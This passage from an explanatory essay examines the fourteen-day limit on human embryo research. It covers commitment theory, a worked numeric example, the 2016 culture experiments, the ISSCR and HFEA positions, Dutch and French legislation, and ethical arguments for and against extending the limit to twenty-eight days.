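A second objection is that endorsing a limit nobody can yet reach doesn't show whether the endorser is sincere. In 1984, a scientist who would have carried on past day fourteen could endorse the limit as easily as one who would have stopped even if her embryos were thriving, because neither could reach it.

The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem between governments, which often want to convince others that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a statement costly. He can sink costs by taking an expensive step beforehand, such as mobilising troops, or he can tie his hands by creating costs that he bears only if he fails to follow through, for example because voters would punish him. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*,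 credits this analysis with separating signalling an intention from committing to it, which scholars had often confused.

The fourteen-day limit required almost no sacrifice in 1984, so support for it probably revealed little about anyone's intentions. Sceptics who make this point about early limits have shown that such limits are poor signals, but not that they are poor commitments, because a promise that is easy to make can still hold if breaking it would have serious consequences for whoever breaks it.

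The British fourteen-day rule involves two promises. Scientists promise not to break the rule, and the threat of prosecution deters them from doing so. Parliament promises not to change it. No court will punish Parliament for breaking that promise, but changing or abandoning the limit would take time and votes and damage Parliament's reputation.

### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a limit can require little sacrifice when adopted and still last. Suppose that crossing the limit would be worth 100 a year, for ever, to the people it restrains. Nobody can cross it now. There is a 20 per cent chance that crossing will become feasible in thirty years, and otherwise it never will. People discount the future at 5 per cent a year, so 105 next year is worth the same to them as 100 today.

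On the day crossing the limit becomes feasible, the freedom to do it is worth 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000, because 2,000 invested at 5 per cent would pay 100 a year for ever. When the limit is adopted, there is only a one in five chance that this freedom will ever be worth anything, which reduces the 2,000 to 400. Discounting that 400 over thirty years at 5 per cent means dividing it by 1.05³⁰, or about 4.32, which gives a value at adoption of about 93.

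People who adopt the limit therefore give up something worth 93 to them when they adopt it, and 2,000 if crossing it becomes feasible. Whether they would still keep to it at that point depends on the amendment cost. Suppose this is 500 for a professional guideline and 2,500 for a statute.

| | Guideline | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the limit at adoption, if people keep it | 93 | 93 |
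| Cost of keeping the limit once crossing is feasible | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Amendment cost | 500 | 2,500 |
| Net gain from abandoning the limit | 1,500 | −500 |
| Result | The limit falls | The limit stands |

The two limits have the same wording and seem equally easy to adopt, but only one survives, because it is harder to change.

A person who means to keep the guideline gives up 93. Someone who secretly plans to cross the limit when the time comes and accept the loss of 500 gives up only about 23, which is 500 reduced for probability and delay in the same way. The people least likely to keep the guideline therefore give up the least by supporting it, so an observer can learn very little from their support. Under the statute, the secret plan makes no sense because abandoning the limit would lose more than it gained, so an observer need not know who is sincere.

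The statute could still fall. This would happen if crossing were worth more than 125 a year, or if people discounted the future at 3 per cent, since 100 a year for ever would then be worth about 3,333. Pressure can also start before anyone reaches the limit. Suppose that in year twenty a laboratory proves that crossing will certainly be feasible ten years later. The value lost by keeping the limit would rise that day from about 246 to about 1,228, although nobody could cross it yet.

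The assumptions of thirty years and a probability of 0.2 favor the early limit, because the Warnock committee's members reportedly expected faster progress. If they had seen a probability of 0.8 that crossing it would be feasible within ten years, the loss from the same limit would have been about 982 at adoption, more than ten times as much. They still adopted it with little resistance over the number of days. Perhaps few people had worked out what the third week might be worth, or perhaps scientists cared far more about keeping the first two.

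The model's largest omission is that it treats everyone the limit restrains as a single party that both gains from crossing it and bears the burden of amending it. In practice, researchers and patients would gain, while a minister would have to find the parliamentary time and face the critics. A limit that is easy to amend could survive because nobody who would benefit is in a position to change it. A small, well-organised group might also get a hard-to-amend limit changed if it could pass the burden on to others.

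The model also leaves out whatever the limit protects, so it cannot show whether the limit should stand. A statute that survives might be preventing a grave wrong, or it might be withholding a benefit of 2,000 for a reason that no longer persuades anyone, which is the outcome Collingridge feared. The model also allows only two choices, keeping the limit or abandoning it. In practice, a parliament could move the limit by a few days, probably more easily than it could abolish it, and a researcher could look for a country that has no limit.

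Finally, the example keeps the amendment cost fixed, but Schelling gives reasons to think it can grow. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that no nation had used an atomic weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took him to imply that those years were an investment, which made any decision to use the weapons graver. In the example, a guideline whose amendment cost started at 500 and rose by just under 5 per cent a year would survive, because the cost would reach 2,000 by year thirty.

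An unwritten understanding can be at least as hard to undo as a statute. In 1953 President Eisenhower's government declared that it would treat nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions, and Schelling thinks the taboo on using them survived partly because it existed in people's minds and not on paper. He also describes how an official who dislikes such a taboo can try to weaken it by breaking it when little is at stake, so that it will no longer be in the way when more is.

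But Johnson was counting years in which governments had the weapons and did not use them. Nobody can break an early limit in its first years, so obeying it then takes no restraint. Laws, careers and habits can still form around the limit during that time and may make it harder to change. They are a less certain investment than Schelling's, because nobody has yet had to give anything up to keep to the limit.

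## What happened to the rule once embryos could be kept for thirteen days?

For its first twenty-five years in British law, the fourteen-day rule barely constrained scientists. That changed in 2016, when two teams grew human embryos well into the second week and then stopped. Since then, nobody is known to have published an experiment that went past day fourteen, and no country appears to have replaced the limit with a longer one. But the main international society of stem cell scientists dropped its ban on going past fourteen days in 2021, and the British regulator has asked for the limit to be raised to twenty-eight days.

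### The two experiments of 2016

Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues at Rockefeller University in New York published *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo*, and Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues at Cambridge published *Self-organization of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*. Both teams let embryos attach to a dish instead of a uterus, in a fluid that supplied nutrients but contained no cells from a womb. The embryos still organised themselves, and their inner cells began to form the flat disc and the fluid-filled spaces that normally appear during implantation.

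Accounts differ on how long the embryos developed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on the ethics of medicine and biology, published two briefings in November 2025, both titled *The 14-day rule for embryo research*. The briefing on the science gives twelve to thirteen days and adds that the embryos did not reproduce every aspect of normal development. According to the briefing on ethics, both teams reached fourteen days and then destroyed the embryos. The lower figure agrees with *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. The higher figure may include the day on which the work had to end.

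Whether the rule was binding yet depends on the condition of the embryos on day thirteen. If they were already failing, the teams gave up very little by stopping, but if they were thriving, the rule ended experiments that would otherwise have continued. The published work cannot show which was true, because no team kept its embryos in culture longer.

British bodies have become more confident that the law, rather than technique, now sets the limit. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics told parliamentarians that scientists were destroying embryos at the limit because the law required it, and no longer because their methods failed. Its ethics briefing called it "likely" that laboratories could have gone past day fourteen for almost ten years. An opinion piece on the news site PoliticsHome treats culture beyond fourteen days as already possible. These claims are inferences, since no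 published experiment has shown a human embryo developing on day fifteen.

The best support for the idea that human embryos could be grown for longer comes from monkey embryos, which researchers have kept developing in the laboratory until about day twenty-seven. Of the papers the Council cites, Gong, Bai and colleagues (2023) followed embryos to the beginning of organ formation, and Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed them to the formation of the neural tube. Human embryos reach these stages after day fourteen, when the rule bars scientists from studying them in a dish. The Council adds that the monkey methods are not yet efficient or repeatable, partly because the embryo and its supporting tissues must both grow. Human embryos also develop and implant differently from monkey embryos, so the same methods might not take them as far.

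Methods for culturing human embryos have improved too. Xiang, Yin and colleagues (2020) described a three-dimensional culture system that reportedly helped embryos survive and develop better, and other researchers are adding cells from the lining of the womb. A laboratory trying to reach day fifteen would therefore have better methods than the teams of 2016 had. The rule prevents such attempts, at least where it has legal force, but nobody knows how often they would succeed.

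### No known breach

The Nuffield Council commissioned two reviews of embryo research in early 2025, from Victoria Boydell and Elizabeth Bohm. One covered British work published since 1990, and the other a sample of international work published since 2017. Neither found a study in which anyone had cultured a human embryo beyond fourteen days, even in places where this might be legal.

This finding is weaker in Britain because keeping an embryo past the limit can lead to ten years in prison, so a scientist who did it is unlikely to report it in a journal. Licensing gives some further reassurance, since applicants must show that their experiments have clear end points and that their records would let an auditor confirm when each embryo's culture ended. A false record could still hide a breach, but in most laboratories more than one person would have to stay silent.

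The regulator's figures add little evidence that the rule was followed. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026) record no enforcement action in 2025 against any of its 134 licensed centres, but most of those centres are fertility clinics with no reason to keep an embryo for two weeks.

The absence of studies from places without a legal limit is more interesting, because a laboratory there could openly publish the first fifteen-day human embryo and would probably become famous for it. Either the methods are not yet good enough, or scientists, funders and journals still treat fourteen days as the limit. The second explanation would fit the behaviour of the American team in 2016, which stopped even though no statute required it to. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish between the two explanations, and the international review covered only a sample of the literature.

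Compliance since 2016 is still better evidence than earlier compliance, because a laboratory that destroys embryos in their second week may be giving up research it could otherwise do. But few laboratories have been in that position. Britain has eighteen licensed projects using live human embryos, and much of the published British work deals with infertility treatment or genetic testing before implantation, which should rarely require keeping embryos beyond the first week.

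### The guideline changed and the statutes did not

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) is a professional association that writes guidelines for scientists in many countries. Its guidelines included the fourteen-day rule as a prohibition until 2021. That year, five years after the two experiments, the society lifted the prohibition without setting a new time limit. The Nuffield Council cites the revised guidelines as an example of case-by-case review, in which a committee judges each proposal on its merits.

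This changed nothing for British scientists, who must still obey the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. It mattered more in the United States, where no statute sets a limit and professional guidance was one of the few written restraints.

In November 2023 the British regulator, the HFEA, published proposals for modernising fertility law but left the fourteen-day limit for further work. In October 2024 its scientific advisers agreed that there was a case for a longer limit. They discussed twenty-eight days most but did not recommend a specific limit.

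Fourteen members of the HFEA, nine of them lay people, met on 20 November 2024. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024), they agreed "with a clear majority" to recommend changing the law to set a new fixed upper limit of twenty-eight days. A scientist who needed more than fourteen days would have to say exactly how many and justify them, and would receive only the minimum the research required.

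The proposal therefore keeps a fixed limit but moves it from day fourteen to day twenty-eight. Between those days, a licensing committee would decide how long each embryo could be kept alive. Members wanted the fixed upper limit to support public confidence and to let researchers know where they stood. Mary Warnock gave similar reasons for counting days.

Peter Thompson, the regulator's chief executive, acknowledged in the HFEA's public statement that the decision belonged to Parliament. The government has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. In July 2025 Karin Smyth, a health minister, replied to a general question about updating fertility law that ministers had met the regulator's chair and were considering its priorities (Parallel Parliament, *Fertility*, 2025). The following January Baroness Merron, another health minister, wrote in reply to a question about digital clinics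 that the government was "continuing to engage" with the regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, 2026).

In March 2026 the health department's chief scientific adviser, Lucy Chappell, promised to consider how the proposals could go forward. Two months later the government left them out of the King's Speech, which sets out the bills it plans to introduce. The regulator's chair called the omission "disappointing", according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026).

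Members of the House of Lords tried to keep the subject under discussion. Baroness Deech, who once chaired the regulator, opened a debate on the adequacy of fertility law (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). In its briefing for the debate, the regulator wrote that much of the 1990 Act was still fit for purpose but that other parts were increasingly out of date (HFEA, *House of Lords debate*, 2026). In July, during an exchange about the unproven extras that some clinics sell with IVF, a minister told the Lords that the government was considering a range of reforms (Westminster Brief, *IVF Treatment*).

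The government may also be waiting for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which is reviewing the rule and has consulted more than a hundred members of the public at a "Citizens' Summit". The Council intends to map the options and their implications rather than campaign for one. It first promised its final report for the middle of 2026 and later for the autumn, but the report does not appear to have come out by early December. On its *Public dialogue* page, updated on 3 December, the Council was still inviting visitors to explore three possible futures for the rule.

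### Two newer laws that kept fourteen days

France and the Netherlands have both legislated on embryo research since 2016, and both kept the fourteen-day limit. Keeping it in a new law required a decision, whereas a parliament may leave an old limit alone simply because it is busy.

The French bioethics law of 2 August 2021 allows research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, reports that French law limits embryo culture to fourteen days, forbids creating embryos for research, and requires the national biomedicine agency to approve each project.

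The Dutch case is more revealing, because Dutch legislators had been advised to extend the limit. In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, an official advisory body, recommended a limit of twenty-eight days. The lower house passed a bill on embryo research by 90 votes to 59 in December 2025, and the Senate approved it by 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026. Infobae (2026) reports that scientists may keep embryos created under the new law for no more than fourteen days.

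The Dutch bill was meant to let scientists create embryos for research, which the law had forbidden. Its sponsors wanted scientists to study the first hours after fertilisation, and embryos left over from fertility treatment are already too old for that. This research did not require keeping embryos into a third week, so the bill does not show that parliament weighed twenty-eight days against fourteen and preferred fourteen.

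The sponsors also had a good reason not to ask for more. If two supporters had voted against the bill, it would have failed by 37 votes to 36. Ilse Bezaan, a senator from the right-wing Party for Freedom, was already calling it "morally reprehensible" and warning of a knock-on effect. A longer limit would have given such opponents another argument. The reported objections were to creating embryos in order to destroy them, an issue that had also divided the Warnock committee far more than the number of days did.

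The table sets the ISSCR guideline beside the three national laws.

| Rule | Who can change it | What has happened since 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guideline | The society itself | The society lifted its prohibition in 2021 | Case-by-case review |
| British Act of 1990 | Parliament | The regulator recommended twenty-eight days in 2024 | Fourteen days or the primitive streak |
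| French bioethics law | Parliament | Parliament passed a new law in 2021 | Fourteen days |
| Dutch embryo law | Parliament | Official advisers recommended twenty-eight days in 2023; the Senate passed a reform in 2026 | Fourteen days |

Other countries may extend the limit first. The HFEA's staff told its members in 2024 that Sweden and Norway were also considering an extension. According to the Nuffield Council, some places that permit embryo research have no fourteen-day limit.

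### Expert bodies have changed their minds

The fourteen-day rule has lost considerable authority among the people who advise on the statutes, though the statutes' wording does not show it. In 2017, the Nuffield Council held a workshop on the limit and saw no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer. Since then, the ISSCR, the Dutch Health Council and the British regulator have concluded that scientists should sometimes be able to go past fourteen days, and opinion surveys suggest that some of the British public is open to this.

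The idea of an externally imposed limit on embryo culture has kept more of its authority than the figure of fourteen days. The ISSCR gave up a fixed number, while the British and Dutch bodies still want one and disagree with the Warnock committee only about what it should be. None of the three proposed letting each laboratory decide for itself.

Even within the HFEA, the vote for change was not unanimous. No national parliament appears to have followed the advice so far.

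Embryo models raise a different problem, because scientists can use them to study something very like the third week of development without breaking the fourteen-day rule. Some models closely resemble parts of an embryo at eighteen to twenty-one days, although they generally lack the region where the brain develops and the tissues needed for implantation. British embryo regulation does not cover them, and the only specific controls are in a voluntary code published in 2024 by the Progress Educational Trust (PET) and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network. Treating models as embryos would close the gap, but the Nuffield Council thinks this would be disproportionate and points to Australia, where a similar reading of the law has effectively halted the research. It wants Parliament to define models as distinct from embryos and ban implanting them in a human or an animal for reproduction.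 Writing for PET, the Council also called for safeguards against models that could feel pain or have awareness. The fourteen-day rule could therefore stay unchanged while more of the research it was meant to restrain moves to models it does not cover.

### Why the statutes have survived

The guideline and the British Act look like the earlier invented example, in which a statute outlasted an easily amended guideline. The ISSCR could revise its own document, while the British limit is in section 3 of an Act that Parliament has updated only once in thirty-five years, by PoliticsHome's count. Some parts of British embryo law can be changed more easily, without a new Act. In 2001, for instance, regulations amended the list of purposes for which scientists may use embryos.

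But the ISSCR is an association of scientists, some of whom might use the extra days, while most members of Parliament would gain nothing from them personally. Parliament might keep the limit even if it were easy to change, so the comparison cannot show that it has kept the limit because a statute is harder to amend than a guideline.

The Dutch vote is a partial test of whether the limit lasted because it was hard to amend. The sponsors had already taken an embryo bill through both houses, and adding fourteen days to the limit would have needed little extra parliamentary time. A shortage of time therefore cannot explain why they kept the old limit, but a shortage of votes might. Either shortage makes a rule hard to amend, and with a margin of three, votes were probably the greater obstacle.

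Low priority is a large part of why Britain has not changed the limit. The regulator's proposals for reform cover fines, patient protection and clinics' online services as well as embryo research, and ministers have mostly been answering questions about those other subjects. The day limit directly affects few people. The Nuffield Council quotes an estimate that patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019. A minister who used parliamentary time to change the limit would start a moral argument on behalf of eighteen research projects, most of which may not need the change. Low priority explains little about the French and Dutch laws, because legislators there were writing about embryos anyway.

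Continuing moral support is harder to measure. Legislators who write fourteen days into a new law may believe in the limit, or they may copy it because other countries use it and nobody will ask them to defend it. This is how one would expect a focal point to work, and it could keep the number in place long after people stopped finding the original reasons convincing. The narrow Dutch vote shows that embryo research still troubles many legislators, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they think day fourteen is morally different from day twenty.

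Few laboratories seem to be trying to go beyond the limit. This explanation fits the widest range of evidence because it covers Britain, France and the Netherlands as well as places where no law forbids longer cultures but nobody has published one. Research on days seven to fourteen is still at an early stage, and the Nuffield Council reports the argument that this makes an extension premature. If few laboratories need more time, the statutes have been tested less than the ten years since 2016 would suggest.

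### Whether the limit keeps scientists away from day fourteen

Few laboratories culture embryos for close to fourteen days, and the limit itself could be the reason. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust (PET), argues that the rule "dissuades researchers from pursuing projects that even approach 14 days", because permission and funding for such projects are harder to obtain. On this view, a longer limit would help research on the second week of development as well as the third.

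The fourteen-day rule could plausibly deter research that it permits, if many scientists and funders avoid working close to the limit. A scientist planning to stop on day thirteen risks committing a criminal offence if somebody miscounts or the primitive streak appears early, so she might prefer to stop on day ten. A funder might not want to pay for a difficult culture method that gives only a few useful days before the experiment must legally end.

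However, Norcross's charity campaigns for extension, and her statement gives no figures or examples of abandoned projects. Other obstacles could produce the same pattern. Scientists have been able to grow embryos into the second week only since 2016, and embryos are scarce. Patients in Britain must consent to a named project, and only twelve clinics, about a tenth of the total, actively recruit donors. The Nuffield Council heard that a busy laboratory might use around 300 embryos a year, almost half of all those donated in 2019. Many embryos do not survive freezing and thawing.

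Comparing countries could test the claim. If the legal limit were the main deterrent, laboratories in countries without one should publish more work on days ten to fourteen, and perhaps later. The Nuffield Council's reviews found no work after day fourteen, which counts somewhat against Norcross, but they did not compare how much work each country does in the second week. A legal limit might also deter scientists in countries without one, since they share some journals and collaborators with scientists who are bound by it.

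France may provide a clearer test of why the limit survives, as its bioethics law is due for an update soon. Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, asks what the update might change for research on embryos and embryo models. French legislators will already be debating the subject, so supporters of a longer limit will not have to persuade a government to find time for it. If they make a serious proposal and the fourteen-day limit remains, low political priority will be a poor explanation for its survival.

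## Is raising the limit a fair revision or a broken promise?

Laboratories can now grow human embryos to close to day fourteen, but that alone does not justify raising the limit. The Warnock committee expected the technology to arrive, and a limit set in advance would never restrain anyone if it were raised once researchers could reach it. A fair revision needs some other reason, and agreement from more people than the scientists who would benefit. One such reason supports twenty-eight days, the limit reformers most often propose, but most of the other reasons people give for it would also justify a much later limit.

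### The rule as a policy tool

In May 2016, the month in which the two teams published their experiments, Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston called in the journal *Nature* for a fresh look at the rule. Hyun and Johnston work on bioethics, and Wilkerson was an administrator at Rockefeller University, home of one of the two teams. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a “Line in the Sand” Limiting Human Embryo Research*, a summary from Johnston's own institute, gives their argument, which has roughly these steps:

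1. Policymakers adopted the rule to make room for research while accommodating people with very different views of the embryo.
2. They did not intend day fourteen to mark the moment when an embryo acquires moral status.
3. Policymakers may adjust a tool of this kind when circumstances and attitudes change, provided that it still does its job.
4. Circumstances have changed, because research has reached the limit.
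5. It is therefore reasonable to reconsider the limit.

Johnston concluded that after more than thirty-five years there was reason enough to re-examine the rule, and that a re-examination need not end in overturning it.

The record supports the first two steps. The committee wrote that no single stage of development settles the matter, and the bioethicist Sarah Chan interprets its reasoning the same way in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. The committee gave people some assurance that no identifiable individual existed before day fourteen, without implying that one existed on day fifteen. Critics mostly reject the third step or doubt that anyone has met its condition.

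Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston granted that some people might accuse policymakers of moving boundaries "when the limits become inconvenient for science". They wrote that the accusation would be fair if the limit were a moral truth, but that a tool for balancing research against public trust can be "legitimately recalibrated".

National Catholic Register's *The 14 Day Rule for Embryos Is an Offense to Humanity* (2016) quotes that passage and treats it as a confession. It calls the rule an "empty gesture" meant to appease opponents, and says the rule's supposed success is meaningless because nobody could grow embryos past fourteen days anyway. The second point is right about compliance before 2016, but it does not answer the claim that the rule made room for research, which the rule could have done without ever stopping an experiment.

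The complaint about appeasement is harder to dismiss. If policymakers intended the limit partly to reassure people, they can fairly change it only if those people, or most of them, remain reassured. Telling them that the limit was only ever a tool may make them less likely to remain so.

### If the limit rests on a fact about the embryo

In February 2021 Sophia McCully, an ethicist at King's College London, proposed a limit of twenty-eight days in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, Blackshaw and Rodger (2021) replied that she had listed benefits without addressing the Warnock committee's reasons. One of those reasons was that an embryo becomes a definite individual only when the primitive streak appears. Scientists had since become better at growing embryos, but Blackshaw and Rodger wrote that almost forty years of embryology had not significantly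 changed that picture.

In *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, Giulia Cavaliere follows David Hume in arguing that "we have good reason to change the rule" doesn't follow from "embryos can now survive for longer" without a premise about what is valuable. If the limit is based on the embryo's biology, better techniques don't change it.

Biology does not clearly fix the limit at fourteen days. Blackshaw and Rodger divide the argument about individuality into three claims: twinning stops when the primitive streak appears, an embryo that could still become twins is not yet an individual, and an individual that will later be a person already has special moral status.

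Doubts about the first claim could support either a later limit or a much earlier one. Some research suggests that conjoined twins can, very rarely, arise as late as day twenty-one, which might support seven more days. In 2013, however, Gonzalo Herranz proposed that identical twins form when the fertilised egg first divides. If he is right, the committee's reasoning supports a limit close to zero days. Neither his model nor the traditional one has definitive evidence. The second claim is also questionable, because most embryos never split, and one could say that each of these was a single individual all along.

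Other criteria suggest different limits. The committee was reassured that the central nervous system does not begin to form until about day twenty-two, which rules out pain before then. Blackshaw and Rodger cite a recent argument that some experience of pain may be possible from twelve weeks, which is much earlier than older estimates but still far beyond day twenty-eight. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that the fortieth day is important in Judaism as the time when the soul is believed to be first present, and that many Islamic commentators place its arrival between day forty and day 120. The Council warns against reading these beliefs as blanket approval for research up to day forty.

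People who hold one of these views have good reason to ignore what laboratories can do, but little reason to defend day fourteen in particular unless they accept the argument about individuality. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* argues that if embryos are valuable human beings, the rule should be "removed, not extended". Blackshaw and Rodger conclude that the committee chose fourteen days mainly for pragmatic reasons, so even their case depends on the limit as a compromise.

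### If the limit rests on a compromise

Cavaliere thinks the limit is valuable because it is a compromise, and she gives two arguments for respecting it. The first is that research improves people's lives and cannot continue without public trust, so scientists and governments should preserve that trust. She points out that this argument makes the limit depend on public opinion, so it would support a later limit if the public came to want one. The argument can also become paternalistic if scientists treat every objection as a sign of ignorance.

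Her second argument is that in a democracy, even people who see no value in an embryo should, out of respect, give weight to the views of those who do. Advocates of research tend to count its benefits to society but leave out the harm to people who feel that their society has dismissed their deepest convictions.

Neither argument establishes a particular limit, since twenty-eight days is also a compromise between no research and unlimited research. Cavaliere accepts that the limit might change, but she wants an inquiry into public attitudes and an open debate first. She notes that the original committee struck its balance in private.

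A higher limit would matter more to some opponents than to others. Someone who believes that an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation objects to destroying it at any age, and would see destroying the same embryo two weeks later as hardly worse, although a higher limit might lead laboratories to use more embryos. A gradualist, who thinks an embryo matters more as it develops, could accept experiments on day ten and object strongly to them on day twenty-five. The people who made the moral concession in the 1980s were mostly gradualists, and they have the best claim to a say in any revision.

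It is not clear that anyone promised to keep the limit. According to *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, an American article on health law, none of the early advisory bodies argued that the limit would necessarily last for ever. The firmest opponents never agreed to the compromise. But Chan notes that supporters of research often cited the limit as a safety net when others worried about where the research would lead. People who were reassured by this had some reason to expect the limit to hold once it began to restrict research.

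The moderates' complaint is stronger because scientists benefited first. British scientists have been able to use and destroy embryos under a statutory licence since 1991. In return, the moderates got a fourteen-day limit, which required almost nothing of scientists until 2016. If Parliament raises the limit soon after it starts to bind, the moderates will have gained very little from a compromise that has benefited scientists for decades.

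Supporters of a higher limit can reply that the limit has different consequences now that the research is feasible. In 1984 a ban on studying day twenty withheld nothing from patients, because nobody could have done the research. Now it may prevent researchers from learning about miscarriage. Chan similarly argues that feasibility alone does not justify a change, but that the prospect of useful knowledge is a reason to reconsider the limit.

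This is a fair point, but the burden was foreseeable. The committee's staff had warned in 1983 about a technical breakthrough. People agree to an early limit more easily because its burden lies in the future, so the arrival of that burden isn't a sufficient reason to start again. A better reason for reopening the compromise would be something the parties did not foresee, or a real change in what they value. The regulator's record may be one such reason. Nobody in 1984 could know whether a licensing authority would control embryo research well, and after thirty-five years people can judge it.

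In Britain, only Parliament legally has to agree to a change. Chan wants a much wider discussion that begins early and does not assume that the public's role is to obstruct. She also thinks countries should act together, since scientists may move to whichever country first allows longer cultures. Taken literally, this would let the most reluctant country hold back the others.

Patients who donate embryos also have a stake. The Nuffield Council cites a remark that theirs may be the voice heard least in the debate. In 2017 the HFEA surveyed 188 patients who were about to start IVF, were undergoing it or had recently finished. Fifty-eight per cent would rather donate embryos to research than let clinics discard them, and 6 per cent preferred disposal. These figures concern donation in general, and a patient who supports five days of research might feel differently about twenty-eight.

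### Warnock's later defence of the number

In an article published in early 2017, Warnock admitted that the charge of arbitrariness was partly justified, since the committee could have picked a different number, "though not very greatly different". Scientists had persuaded her that even two or three more days would reveal a surprising amount. She still wanted to keep the limit for now, and suggested that researchers first make full use of the days they already had. She was not proud of her "timidity", which she said had "everything to do with politics" and nothing to do with science.

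Opponents of the 1990 Act had predicted that scientists would soon disregard any numerical limit, as they believed doctors had done with late abortions. Warnock thought the comparison weak because human necessity can justify exceptions for late abortions, but no similar need justifies keeping an embryo alive in a dish. Yet she conceded that opponents could now argue more plausibly, though not prove, that the rule had survived only because nobody had the technique to break it.

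She concluded that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope. Changing the limit would probably take an inquiry as elaborate as her own, and reopening the law might risk all the progress made since 1990. She was firmer in a later interview with BioNews, saying she personally would not want the limit to change. She believed the definite number was the only reason the legislation had passed.

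Warnock's best-known argument is that everyone can count to fourteen, so courts don't have to settle disputes about an embryo's stage of development. The argument supports a twenty-eight-day limit equally well. Chan cites the same remark in favour of a limit measured in time, whatever its length.

Warnock's point about invariability supports fourteen in particular, because fourteen is the number already in place. But she did not apply the point fully. She wanted the obstacle to stay only "for the time being", so she was arguing for delay, not for an invariable limit. Blackshaw and Rodger agreed with her in 2021, when most discoveries still came from the first seven days of development.

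Her fear of losing everything has been partly tested once. The Dutch parliament reopened its embryo law and made it more permissive, so reopening a law need not make it stricter. But the Dutch kept the fourteen-day limit, and nobody yet knows what happens when a government tries to change it.

### Twenty-eight days and the slippery slope

King's College London's *Extend 14-day human embryo research limit to 28 days, urges ethicist* (2021) reports McCully's view that research on later embryos is now essential for finding ways to prevent recurrent miscarriage and developmental abnormalities. Blackshaw and Rodger add that she hopes for better IVF and a way to test the safety of gene editing. The Nuffield Council mentions heart defects and spina bifida, but notes that the medical benefits are hypothetical. Lancaster University's *Double time limit for embryo research to further research into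 IVF* reports that the ethicists John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord see no "compelling moral arguments" against doubling the limit in countries that already permit embryo research.

Opponents answer with the slippery slope argument, which has two versions. In one, they predict that a parliament that raises the limit once will raise it again. McCully replied that strict regulation makes it illegal to slide down the slope. Blackshaw and Rodger thought she had missed the point, because a higher limit is exactly the slide that opponents of the 1990 Act predicted. They are right that the law doesn't answer this prediction, since Parliament can move the limit even if the threat of prison keeps scientists within it.

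Chan has a better reply. She compares the limit to a fence that people can stand behind while they examine the ground ahead and decide whether to move the fence. She adds that some slopes ought to be slippery, and her examples include votes for women and same-sex marriage. This may persuade people who are unsure about research on older embryos. It doesn't reassure those who are sure such research is wrong, because they fear that society will gradually stop agreeing with them.

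The record is not enough to tell whether the prediction is right. No parliament is known to have raised the limit, but for most of its history there was no reason to. Cavaliere, however, notes that in 2015 Britain approved two techniques that replace faulty mitochondrial DNA. Some saw this as crossing a long-standing line against heritable genetic changes soon after it became practical to do so.

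The second version of the objection is about logic, and it is easier to test. If a reason for allowing day twenty-eight applies equally to day sixty, people who accept that reason will have trouble refusing day sixty later.

| Reason for going beyond fourteen days | Where the reason would stop |
|---|---|
| Laboratories can probably do it | Wherever technique stops, which keeps changing |
| The research could help patients | Wherever there is nothing useful left to learn |
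| An embryo too old to implant cannot become a person | Close to the age at which a fetus could survive |
| Scientists can study older embryos in other ways | About day 28, or perhaps day 35 |
| The public accepts it | Wherever public acceptance ends |

The third reason comes from the philosopher Elselijn Kingma, whom McCully cites. By day fourteen an embryo in a dish can no longer implant in a womb, so on this view it has lost its potential to become a human being. Blackshaw and Rodger object that the same reasoning would allow experiments on fetuses of twenty weeks or more. Kingma herself notes that the argument fails once anyone can grow a child outside the body, and it would then fail for embryos of every age.

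Only the fourth reason supports stopping near day twenty-eight. Researchers call the period from day fourteen to about day twenty-eight a "black box", because it falls between the legal limit and the age at which tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available. Once they can use that tissue, they have less need for embryos in a dish. This reason doesn't depend on how long embryos can survive in culture, so better techniques would not justify raising the limit further.

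This reasoning does not give an exact number, though. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* uses it to arrive tentatively at thirty-five days. The paper first considers ten other possible markers, from the first nervous tissue to full term, and finds no compelling line before the age at which a fetus could survive. The Nuffield Council notes that access to tissue is limited. If a country reduced the supply further by restricting abortion, the same argument would favour a later limit there.

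Calum MacKellar of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics rejects all arguments from usefulness. Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes him as writing in 2016 that Britain cannot continue to "prohibit what is useless and legalise what becomes useful". This is a serious objection to the first two reasons in the table, but it has less force against the fourth, under which some possible and useful research would still be forbidden because scientists had another way to do it.

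Chan calls twenty-eight days a modest change because laboratories would still be very far from growing a viable human being. The change is modest by that measure, but it is larger when judged by the committee's reasons for the limit. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* places the first electrical signs of a future heartbeat at about week three, the first apparent blood flow through the future heart at the end of week four, and the tissue that will become the central nervous system at weeks three to four. A twenty-eight-day limit would therefore give up the committee's second safeguard, which was to stop before the nervous system began to form.

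### What surveys and public dialogues have found

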